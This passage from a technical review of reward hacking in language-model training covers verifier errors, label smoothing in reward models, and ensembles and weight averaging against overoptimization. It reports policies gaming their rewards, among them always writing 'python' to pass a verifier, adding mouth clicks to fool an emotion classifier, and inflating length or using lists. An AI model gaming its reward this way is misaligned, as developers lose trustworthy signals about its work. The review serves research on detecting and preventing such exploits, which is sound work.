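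Moya and colleagues also prove that a method needs some outside information to guarantee that it reduces exploits rather than right answers. Their argument compares two cases with the same two groups of accepted responses. In the first case, one group contains the right answers and the other contains the exploits. In the second case, the groups are swapped. The verdicts and everything else recorded during training are the same in both cases, so a method that relies only on that record must change the policy in the same way. If it reduces exploits in one case, it reduces right answers in the other. Randomly flipping verdicts doesn't help, because the flips contain no information about correctness. The proof only rules out a guarantee for every possible case, so a method could still succeed on a particular task, especially if developers know something about what right answers look like.

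### Are biased ratings worse than noisy labels?

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the same question about human raters. Simplicia, its optimist, cites Rolnick and colleagues' finding that a network can learn to read digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings would lead to disaster when they might only reduce performance slightly.

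A reply in the comments quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts ratings well will predict those errors too, and a policy that maximizes the predicted ratings will learn to produce responses that raters misjudge. Another commenter adds that in the digit experiments the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one. When raters are usually wrong about some kind of response, the most common label for it is wrong.

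Optimists reply that this describes perfect optimization, which real training doesn't carry out. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining on human text. RLHF adjusts them only slightly, and the KL penalty discourages responses that the pretrained model would hardly ever write, such as an attempt to bribe a rater. Critics answer that human text contains plenty of reasoning about threats and promises, so the penalty may not rule these out. They add that pretraining could make raters' weaknesses easier to exploit.

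#### Regular and scattered errors

The experiments support the claim that regular errors are worse than random ones. Accepting a random half of wrong answers lowered Qwen's score on the arithmetic task by 3.4 points, while always accepting "python" lowered it by 85. For a closer comparison, Li and colleagues kept the number of errors fixed and changed only how regular they were. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 weights, on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, which either changed every time or stayed the same throughout.

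At the start, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for every problem, the share ended at 16%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The difference was much clearer under GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 with the same one.

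The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer less likely on the others too. Scattered errors therefore tend to cancel, much like random label errors in training a classifier, but an error that recurs on every problem is not corrected this way. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether errors were recurring or scattered. In another test, they removed equal numbers of errors from a verifier in two ways, and removing the recurring error led to accuracy up to 38 points higher than removing the scattered ones.

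Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. In one study they cite, a policy found an error in a language model judge, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. In another, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward, but the policy didn't learn to exploit them and held-out accuracy was unaffected. The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

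#### Pretraining and the KL penalty

Pretraining can protect a policy from some reward errors and expose it to others. The Qwen model that never wrote "python" was safe from that trigger, and rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear. But errors triggered by the model's common habits are dangerous, and a more capable model can produce more kinds of exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that some policies avoided an exploit only because they were too weak to produce it.

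Li and colleagues explain that, under the best policy for a given KL penalty, two responses to a prompt that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's mix of exploits and right answers. This helps if training would otherwise amplify the exploits, but does harm if training would have removed them. In the experiment with scattered errors, a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

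This also qualifies the earlier estimate that an exploit found in 1 of 10,000 responses could grow to 69% of the best policy's output. That estimate assumed the policy couldn't raise its 60% success rate on honest work. If the policy could learn to answer correctly every time, the exploit would rise only to about 1 response in 6,000. The optimist's argument about the KL penalty is therefore strongest for problems the policy can learn to solve, and weakest where cheating is the only reliable way to earn the reward.

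## Noisy and softened labels in reward model training

Noise can also enter before the policy starts training, through the preference labels that a reward model learns from. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, unlike a verifier whose verdicts are flipped at random, so any mistakes it learned from noisy labels persist and a policy can learn to exploit them. Developers can soften the labels instead of flipping them at random.

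### The Bradley–Terry loss and its smoothed form

Reward models usually turn raters' choices between pairs of responses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. If $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's, raters prefer the first with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

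A score gap of 0 means raters split evenly, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% of them prefer the first response. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the preferred response's score minus the other's.

If each label flips with probability $\epsilon$, the expected loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

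Label smoothing with targets of $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ gives the same expression without flipping any labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *GRAM* that this expression equals $-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\Delta$, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows with the gap $\Delta$.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response. The ordinary loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. With flips or smoothing, it is lowest when

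$$\sigma(\Delta) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, a preference of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and the score gap shrinks from 4.60 to 2.11.

| Raters preferring the first response | Gap with ordinary labels | Gap with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 | 32% |

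Smoothing compresses extreme gaps most, as bounding the reward would, and the preferred response still scores higher as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. A stronger KL penalty instead weakens all gaps by the same factor. The penalty would have to more than double to reduce the influence of the 4.60 gap as much as smoothing does, and this would also cut the influence of the 0.41 gap by more than half, whereas smoothing cuts it by a fifth.

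Some losses do not compress the gaps. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use losses for which $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)$ is constant. Random flips then multiply the expected loss by $1-2\epsilon$ and add a constant, so the scores that minimize it stay the same. They prove that a reward that keeps the correct ranking is enough to improve the policy. The proof concerns random label errors, though, and an exploit that raters actually prefer would also keep its rank.

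### What softer labels can correct

Smoothing helps most when the reward model is overconfident based on little evidence. If a pair of responses appears in the data once, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. With smoothing of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20. This limit matters when training includes a KL penalty, since the penalty can offset a finite reward but not an unlimited one.

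Label smoothing does much less to correct for a feature that raters consistently reward. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, smoothing reduces the longer answer's lead in reward from 1.39 to 1.05, and the policy still gets more reward for writing at length. More data doesn't help, because the labels correctly record what the raters chose.

The limit of 2.20 also applies only to pairs in the training data. If one response beats a second and the second beats a third, the two gaps add up, so the gap between the first and third can exceed 2.20. Nothing limits the score of a response unlike any in the training data, and the reward model often misjudges such responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the responses from three PPO runs by whether they contained a token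 that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. They paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs without such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs with them. Responses containing unlikely tokens also became more common as training went on.

Ordinary smoothing also ignores how much evidence supports each label. Suppose response A beats B in 73% of 1,000 comparisons, and C beats A in their only comparison. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, A scores 0.77 higher than B, and C scores 2.20 higher than A, so C still has the highest score because of a single label.

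### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) try to fix this problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They argue that ordinary training on unevenly sampled preferences is the root cause of both reward model overfitting and policy overoptimization.

Their main example, which is close to the one above, has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, fully minimizing the ordinary loss puts its score infinitely far above the first response's, and a policy with no KL penalty chooses a response whose true reward is 0. The researchers prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem where such a failure has a probability of at least 9%.

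This analysis may also explain why developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data. If all scores start equal, a single gradient step over the whole dataset changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the best response would have about 731 wins and 269 losses against the second, plus one loss to the third, for a net of +461. The third response would have a net of +1. A response with few comparisons therefore can't get an extreme score, even if it is excellent and should score high.

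Iterative Data Smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels as well as the model. After each pass, it moves every label $y$, which starts at 1 or 0, toward the reward model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current score gap, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the labels move. For a pair with many comparisons, the gap quickly settles near its true value, before the labels have changed much. If a pair has few comparisons, the gap stays near zero, so the prediction stays near 0.5 and the label moves toward it. With $\gamma = 0.001$, a label of 1 on such a pair falls to about 0.68 after 1,000 passes and 0.52 after 3,000, when it has little further effect on the model.

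The process must stop before it converges. Zhu and colleagues prove that at convergence, every label becomes 0.5 and every response gets the same score. They also designed a version without this flaw, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary experiments.

#### The experiments

In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, the test loss of ordinary training fell and then rose, while that of Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. A policy trained on the smoothed scores reached the best reward when the KL constraint was loose, and one trained on ordinary scores overoptimized. Each setting had only one random seed, and Zhu and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

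The language model experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The proxy reward models had 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the policy had 125 million, and $\gamma$ was 0.7. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss with Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. During PPO training, the gold reward began to decline within a few thousand steps with an ordinary proxy but kept rising with the smoothed one.

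For both methods, the researchers chose the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the ordinary proxy wasn't simply overtrained. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar test accuracy, but the policies trained with them differed clearly in gold reward. The published results are curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

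Gao and colleagues had always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, but Zhu and colleagues drew each label at random according to the gold model's preference probabilities. If the gold model gave a response a 70% chance of being preferred, the other response was marked as preferred 30% of the time. This set-up favoured the method because the labels contained the random errors that the method is meant to correct but none of the consistent biases of human raters. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias, as well as variance, may contribute to overoptimization.

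The method could make things worse when raters are biased. Suppose the reward model has learned to favour long answers and gives a short answer a 20% chance of winning, but the rater correctly preferred the short one. With $\gamma = 0.7$, one pass lowers the short answer's label from 1 to 0.44, which slightly favours the wrong answer.

### Softening only the doubtful labels

Other researchers have also used models to decide which labels to trust. Doubtful labels are common. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73%.

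Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, each with the data in a different order. For every pair of responses, they subtracted the score of the response labeled worse from the score of the one labeled better, and averaged this gap across the models. The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. To check whether these pairs were mislabeled, they used GPT-4 to label a validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of pairs with the most negative gaps.

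The researchers then softened the labels that the ten models contradicted. They also added a margin to the loss, which encourages a larger gap where the average gap is larger. In PPO without a KL penalty, policies trained on ordinary reward models abruptly moved away from the initial policy late in training, and the perplexity of their responses fluctuated. With the softened labels, the KL divergence grew steadily. The margin alone didn't have this effect, so the softened labels probably caused it. GPT-4 also judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary ones. But the researchers didn't track a gold reward during training, so they can't show whether its peak came later or was higher.

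They conclude that softening helps if developers can identify the noisy labels. The one exception they found was the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where softening improved accuracy even though most of the labels were probably correct. An ordinary reward model fitted these pairs almost immediately while its validation loss rose, apparently because it relied on superficial patterns.

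The ten reward models share their training data, so they can also share its biases. If all of them learn to favour longer answers, their scores will contradict the labels from raters who correctly preferred a short answer.

A different model's labels may avoid some of these shared patterns. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that score each step of a solution. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against a reward model that had learned from the dataset's own step labels, the policy collapsed after about 30 iterations into empty or very short responses. When they replaced those labels with ones from a reward model trained without supervision and kept the same training method, the new reward model didn't produce this collapse. The result shows that changing what labels reward can remove an exploit, but it isn't evidence for adding noise, because the replacement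 labels weren't random.

### Tests against a gold reward

Researchers who randomly flip preference labels usually do it to make training harder. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips a fixed share of labels to imitate unreliable annotators, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses 25% label noise for the same reason.

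Dai and colleagues measured how such noise affects the policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy on them, once with the original labels and once with 15% label noise. The noise lowered the gold reward for every algorithm they tested, including their own, which discourages tokens that would be unlikely in the reward model's training data. Their method still avoided overoptimization.

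Flipping labels gives the same expected loss as smoothing them, but it loses information that smoothing keeps. When raters are almost evenly split, 30,000 labels with 15% flipped determine the score gaps about as precisely as 15,000 clean labels. For pairs on which 90% of raters agree, they are equivalent to fewer than 8,000 clean ones.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested both noise and smoothing. With 25% of labels flipped, most of their reward models led to more severe overoptimization than before. Smoothing at a rate of 0.1 had no consistent effect on accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

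| Reward model | Training pairs | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.2% | 72.1% |

Smoothing improved accuracy on fixed pairs most for Mistral 7B with the smaller dataset. But when Yang, Ding and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B reward model on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold model and then optimized against the reward model, smoothing gave worse results than the other baselines. The proxy score rose while the gold score fell rapidly, both when they picked the best of many responses and when they trained a policy using PPO without a KL penalty. The higher accuracy on fixed pairs therefore didn't make the reward model more resistant to overoptimization. This is a reason for caution about *GRAM*, which also found smoothing very beneficial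 for reward models.

Yang, Ding and colleagues print the smoothed loss with $\sigma(\Delta)$ in both terms, but the second should have $\sigma(-\Delta)$. As written, the formula only multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.8, which would barely affect training with their optimizer. The differences in the table suggest that their code did smooth the labels and that the formula is a misprint, but variation between training runs could also explain the differences. This uncertainty matters because their result is the most direct test of ordinary smoothing against overoptimization.

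A more favourable result comes from speech synthesis. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained a model to speak with a requested emotion, using a reward model that recognizes emotions. With an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raised its score. The researchers then retrained the reward model with label smoothing, blended recordings and adversarial changes to its internal representations. Twenty listeners rated the results from 1 to 5:

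| Training | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Ordinary reward model | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Reward model with all three changes | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The listeners' ratings are a better check than another reward model's scores, and the gain in naturalness suggests that the policy stopped relying on the clicks. But Wang, Gao and colleagues measured the separate effect of smoothing only on emotion recognition. On one Mandarin dataset, smoothing raised accuracy from 64.4% to 72.8%, and adding the blended recordings raised it to 82.3%. On two other datasets, smoothing added less than one percentage point. Smoothing may have contributed little to the more natural speech.

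### Smoothing without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but calculates the gap from the policy's own probabilities. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

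where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model.

*PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for correcting preference labels, cites two earlier ways of handling random label errors. One is conservative DPO, from a 2023 note on noisy preferences, which uses the smoothed loss given above. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap for a single pair is still 2.20, which allows the policy to multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this is a small change to each.

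Robust DPO, introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead tries to undo the effect of the flips. Its loss is

$$\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If labels actually flip with probability $\epsilon$, the robust DPO loss equals the noise-free loss on average. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is $-\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.125\,\Delta$, so it rewards large gaps, whereas conservative DPO penalizes them. This strengthens the incentive to fit any single label with extreme confidence. The robust loss removes the compression of gaps that random label errors cause, but like conservative DPO, it doesn't correct a preference that raters share.

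Smoothing is more likely to help in DPO than in PPO, because DPO's failures are closer to ordinary overfitting. Dai and colleagues point out that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses and doesn't use a reward model to score new ones, so training can't find responses that the reward model overrates. In their experiments, they found that DPO's answers beat those of an overoptimized PPO policy 62% of the time, but beat those of their own reinforcement learning method only 26% of the time.

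Even so, the regularization that protects a DPO policy from unreliable comparisons also prevents large improvements, according to *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025). The paper instead proposes using the comparisons to decide which of the original example answers to replace with the model's own, then retraining the model from scratch on the revised examples. This method did better than DPO with both simulated raters and people working under time limits.

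## Averaging several reward models or taking the lowest score

Two reward models trained on the same preference labels usually make somewhat different mistakes, because they started from different weights or were trained on the data in a different order. A response that exploits one model's mistake may not score well with the other. Developers can therefore score each response with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine the scores. Unlike adding random noise, this can lower the expected reward of an exploit relative to a response that does the task as intended, but not if every model in the ensemble makes the mistake being exploited.

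### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose four reward models give an exploit scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all four give honest work 0.6. Every rule in the table then gives honest work 0.6, but the exploit's score varies widely from rule to rule.

| Rule | Exploit's combined score |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
| Mean | 0.75 |
| Mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance across members ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.66 |
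| Mean minus the standard deviation across members | 0.32 |
| Minimum | 0 |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tried the median and the standard deviation. The last three rules in the table are pessimistic because they lower a score when members disagree about it. Here the variance penalty gives honest work the higher score once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.

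The minimum and the median need scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. When scores are averaged, these constants shift every response's score by the same amount, and GRPO cancels the shift. But if one member's scores for a prompt are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble uses only that member's scores for the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

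A cheaper alternative to the mean is to score each response with one member drawn at random. If member $I$ is equally likely to be any of the $n$ members, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_I] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

which is exactly the mean. The draw adds variance equal to the variance across members. For the exploit above, the reward is 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.43 around the average of 0.75. The random draw saves computation, since each response needs one reward model instead of four, but any protection against the exploit comes from the averaging. (Scoring against a random part of a rubric is an implicit ensemble of the same kind.) With GRPO, it makes sense to draw one member for the whole group, because otherwise the members' different constants would look like differences in quality.

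### How much error averaging removes

Let each member's score equal the true quality plus an error with mean zero and variance $v$, and let $c$ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of size $v$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of size $cv$, so

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{nv + n(n-1)cv}{n^2} = v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

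The part of the error that is specific to each member shrinks as $1/n$, while the shared part $cv$ stays.

| Members | Error variance left at $c=0$ | At $c=0.25$ | At $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 25% | 50% |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of independent members, $n/(1+(n-1)c)$, where $n$ is the number of members and $c$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more never raises the effective number above two.

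They also work out what this means when a developer samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the ensemble overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\bar e)\,\log K}$$

on average, apart from any constant that applies to every response. With five members and $c = 0.5$, this limit is 77% of what it would be with one member. Equivalently, the ensemble reaches the single model's limit for 16 responses at about 102 responses, so it allows more optimization before the error becomes as large.

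This calculation assumes that $v$ and $c$ are known for the distribution the responses come from. Training changes that distribution, and the policy gains most by moving toward responses that all members overrate. The members' errors on those responses have the same sign, whatever their average correlation was at the start.

### Ensembles against a synthetic gold model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* follows the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. The main proxy reward models had 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the layer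 that outputs the score.

For best-of-$n$ selection, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and returned the one with the highest combined score. Compared with the average single reward model, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. As $n$ grew, the gold score never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell with the mean when labels were flipped. All five reward models had learned from the same flipped labels, so they may have shared some of the resulting errors.

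PPO was a harder test, and with no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score. This is the best evidence that pessimism can do something a KL penalty can't, which is to discourage only the responses that ensemble members disagree about. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including useful ones.

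During PPO with noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. So the policy trained on the mean was moving toward responses that some members scored much higher than other members did. Four or five members did better than three, and larger reward models and more training data improved results further.

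### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters where the differences between ensemble members come from. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human preference labels, and those for the third on examples of whether one text follows from another.

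The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training data. The largest ones, for instance, averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged on new responses: when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the model that picked a response rated it higher than models from other runs did. Combining several reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model therefore leaves some errors in place, because the models share them.

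Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did best. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for five models that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train separate policies with stronger and weaker KL penalties. With weaker penalties, policies moved further from the initial one, and the larger model's scores for them fell most clearly when training used a single reward model. Scores also fell in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles they fell only when the members were of the smallest size. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking. PaLM 2 wasn't trained on the preference data, whereas the larger reward model was trained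 on the same data as the ensembles and probably shared some of their errors.

#### Hacks that the ensembles missed

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the policies' outputs and found five habits that averaging hadn't prevented, even with different pretraining:

- The assistant answered with lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, whether raters preferred or rejected them, but the share rose to about half during training.
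- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became very short.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training turned this into a large change. The lists are less clearly a shared error, because the share of lists reached about half with only three of the five individual reward models, though it also did so with the mean of all five. The tests combined the models only by taking the mean, so a pessimistic rule might have produced fewer lists.

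According to Eisenstein and colleagues, disagreement between ensemble members measures uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimates it far from the training data, because all the members extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five reward models have each learned to add about 0.3 points per extra sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between them. For an answer with 50 extra sentences, they add an average of 15 points, with a standard deviation of only 1. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts half a point, and the combined score keeps rising until there are 750 extra sentences. The lowest of the five scores also keeps rising with length, only slightly more slowly than the average.

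### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The earlier "Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" reports that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-$n$. Greater diversity among ensemble members can't explain this more optimistic result, since those members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The earlier study also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization under PPO, so the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

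A more important difference is how each study defined an error. With synthetic labels, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If the gold model overrates lists, a policy that writes lists gets a high gold score and counts as a success. The remaining errors come from the proxies' small size, their limited data and the flipped labels, and these errors probably vary more between ensemble members than a bias in the labels would. Human preference labels contain the raters' consistent biases, which every member learns. Eisenstein and colleagues could find the resulting hacks because they looked at the text as well as the scores.

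The studies also optimized to different degrees. The earlier one ran PPO for 3,000 steps and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of many penalty strengths, roughly to convergence. They note that a policy in mid-training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at its KL divergence, which would hide some reward hacking.

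The studies disagree about taking the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives overall, though the differences were small and the mean was usually the best or close to it. But with their smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where they suspect variance was a bigger problem, pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean. The earlier study used even smaller reward models, and its clearest advantage for pessimism came with noisy labels. So pessimism may help most when the individual reward models are weak and their errors differ.

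### Averaging the weights

Scoring with an ensemble of ten reward models takes ten times as much compute as scoring with one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model of the same size. They fine-tune several copies of a pretrained model with different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders, and sometimes start from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage. Averaging works only because the copies share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough that the weights in between also make good models. This isn't true of networks trained from scratch, even if they start from identical weights.

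In a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the predictions. Neural networks multiply weights across layers, so the two methods can give different scores when the reward models have memorized wrong labels. Suppose a unit's contribution to the score is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Two models have learned a useful feature with the same unit, where both weights are 1. Both have also memorized the same wrong label, but each with a different unit, whose weights are 1 in that model and 0 in the other. Averaging their scores keeps the full error, because both models make it. Averaging their weights gives each memorizing unit two weights of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.25, so together the two units contribute half the original error. The useful unit still contributes 1.

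This is a simple version of Ramé and colleagues' explanation for why, with corrupted labels, averaged weights memorized the wrong labels less than ensembles of predictions did. It also explains a limit of the method, which is that averaging the weights completely preserves a preference for long answers if every run encodes it in the same units.

In their experiments on summarization, a policy trained with averaged weights beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to a model that stood in for human preferences. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the policy's score from a separate control model and delayed the score's collapse but didn't prevent it. The method also can't combine reward models with different pretraining, the kind that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results.

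Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared these methods under PPO with a KL penalty of 0.01, using reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Their own method trains eight subnetworks in each layer of a reward model, then merges the subnetworks' weights. Its stronger versions generally led to higher gold scores than the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty or WARM, though the gold score still declined after its peak. However, the reward models were weak. On a helpfulness test, the three ensemble rules picked the preferred answer 54.6% to 55.0% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors it shared with the reward models.

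### Adding more members

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze policies trained on the mean score of $n$ reward models. They assume that scores are bounded, that each reward model is an independent draw from the same training procedure, and that training finds the best policy for the mean score at a given KL penalty. They prove that if the procedure's average reward model equals the gold reward, the policy's gold reward approaches the best achievable at that penalty as $n$ grows. The guaranteed gap shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many reward models. If the average reward model is biased, the policy instead converges to the best one for the biased reward, and training more copies with new seeds doesn't remove the bias.

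Even a small shared bias can matter, because a response's odds under the best policy grow exponentially with its reward. With the KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ used in earlier examples, if all members overrate a response by 0.25, its odds relative to a correctly scored response rise by a factor of about 520. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe this exponential growth as the mechanism behind reward hacking under weak KL penalties.

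The convergence theorem guarantees little about ensembles of practical size. Its worst-case bound contains the factor $e^{2m/\beta}/\beta$, where $m$ is the largest absolute reward. When $m = 1$ and $\beta = 0.04$, this factor is about $10^{23}$. The researchers ran no experiments with ensembles. The useful part of the theorem is its distinction between errors that another training run would change and errors that it would repeat.

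#### A crowd of evaluators on GSM8K

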